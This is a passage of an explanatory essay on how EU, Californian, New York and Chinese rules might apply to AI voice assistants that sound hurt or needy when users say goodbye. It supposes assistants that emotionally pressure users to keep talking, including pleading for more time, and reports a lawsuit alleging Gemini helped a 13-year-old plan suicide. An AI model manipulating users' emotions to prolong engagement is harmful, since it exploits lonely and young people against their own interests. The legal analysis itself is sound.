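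The company's own tests could be the best evidence. Suppose it randomly gave users a contented or a disappointed farewell, found that the disappointed one kept them talking, and released it. This would help to show both the aim and the effect on behaviour, though not the harm. If the tone had emerged by accident from preference training, the company might argue that it wasn't "purposeful". That defence might fail, particularly if the company had ignored complaints, because the ban also covers effects that the company didn't seek, and the guidelines discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves.

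The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would be easier to apply to a voice in a child's toy, because age is a listed vulnerability. Loneliness is not listed, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the first ban to protect a lonely adult who is neither disabled nor in a particular social or economic situation.

No public decision under either ban seems to have addressed an AI's tone of voice. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, but for breaches of data protection law.

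### California and New York: mostly words and warnings

California's companion chatbot law, which has applied since January 2026, may cover general assistants. Its definition depends partly on what a system can do, and an assistant that remembers people and talks warmly about their lives may be able to meet their social needs. A company could argue that its assistant isn't a companion chatbot because people use it for recipes and spreadsheets.

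A new lawsuit could help to settle whether a chatbot in a search engine counts as a companion under California's companion chatbot law. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl called "Emma" sued Google, alleging that Gemini had helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. She had used it on a school laptop through AI Mode, a chatbot in Google's search engine. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), written by the family's lawyers, says one claim is under the companion chatbot law. Google replied that it has built its crisis hotline information into its AI search features, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that the case has moved from state to federal court. The allegations concern written messages, but if a court decides that a chatbot in a search engine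 is a companion, a talking assistant with a memory would be hard to exclude.

The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, only if it doesn't sustain a relationship and isn't likely to "elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker that sounded wounded at every goodbye could therefore lose its exemption. Its maker would then have to follow the rules on disclosure and self-harm, but the law doesn't forbid the wounded voice itself.

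New York's law, in force since November 2025, is even less likely to cover a goodbye said in a hurt voice. Its definition includes only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. "Are you leaving already?" might count as such a question, but "Okay, talk to you tomorrow" wouldn't, even if it sounded hurt, because it isn't a question.

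If the assistant did qualify as a companion, its maker would have to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. The opening notice wouldn't be required more than once a day. The assistant may say this aloud, and the law doesn't specify how it should sound. A company could comply by having it say "I'm not human" in the same tender voice, which might weaken the message.

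### China: the right to leave a conversation

The Chinese draft fits the problem better because it addresses emotional influence directly. It would prohibit providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation, and from designing services to replace human contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. A regulator could apply these provisions to an assistant's voice without showing that a particular user had suffered significant harm.

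The draft would also require emotional companionship services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice. An assistant that pleads for another five minutes would probably break this rule, but one that sadly says "Okay, talk to you tomorrow" and then hangs up might not, because it lets the user leave. The regulator would decide whether the sadness itself is emotional manipulation, and the maker of a general assistant could also dispute whether it offers emotional companionship. The broad wording lets officials respond to tactics nobody foresaw, but it gives developers little guidance on how much sadness a voice may express.

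When Minnesota considered a bill on AI in psychotherapy in March 2026, the American industry group TechNet called its references to "emotional distress" vague and asked legislators to refer to suicidal or self-harm ideation instead. It wanted rules that companies could "actually understand and follow". A ban on sounding needy would be open to the same objection, since neediness is much more subjective and listeners often disagree about tone. Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by forbidding companies to select or train a voice for its ability to keep people from leaving. Investigators could then examine a company's experiments and training targets without having to decide whether a particular goodbye sounded hurt.
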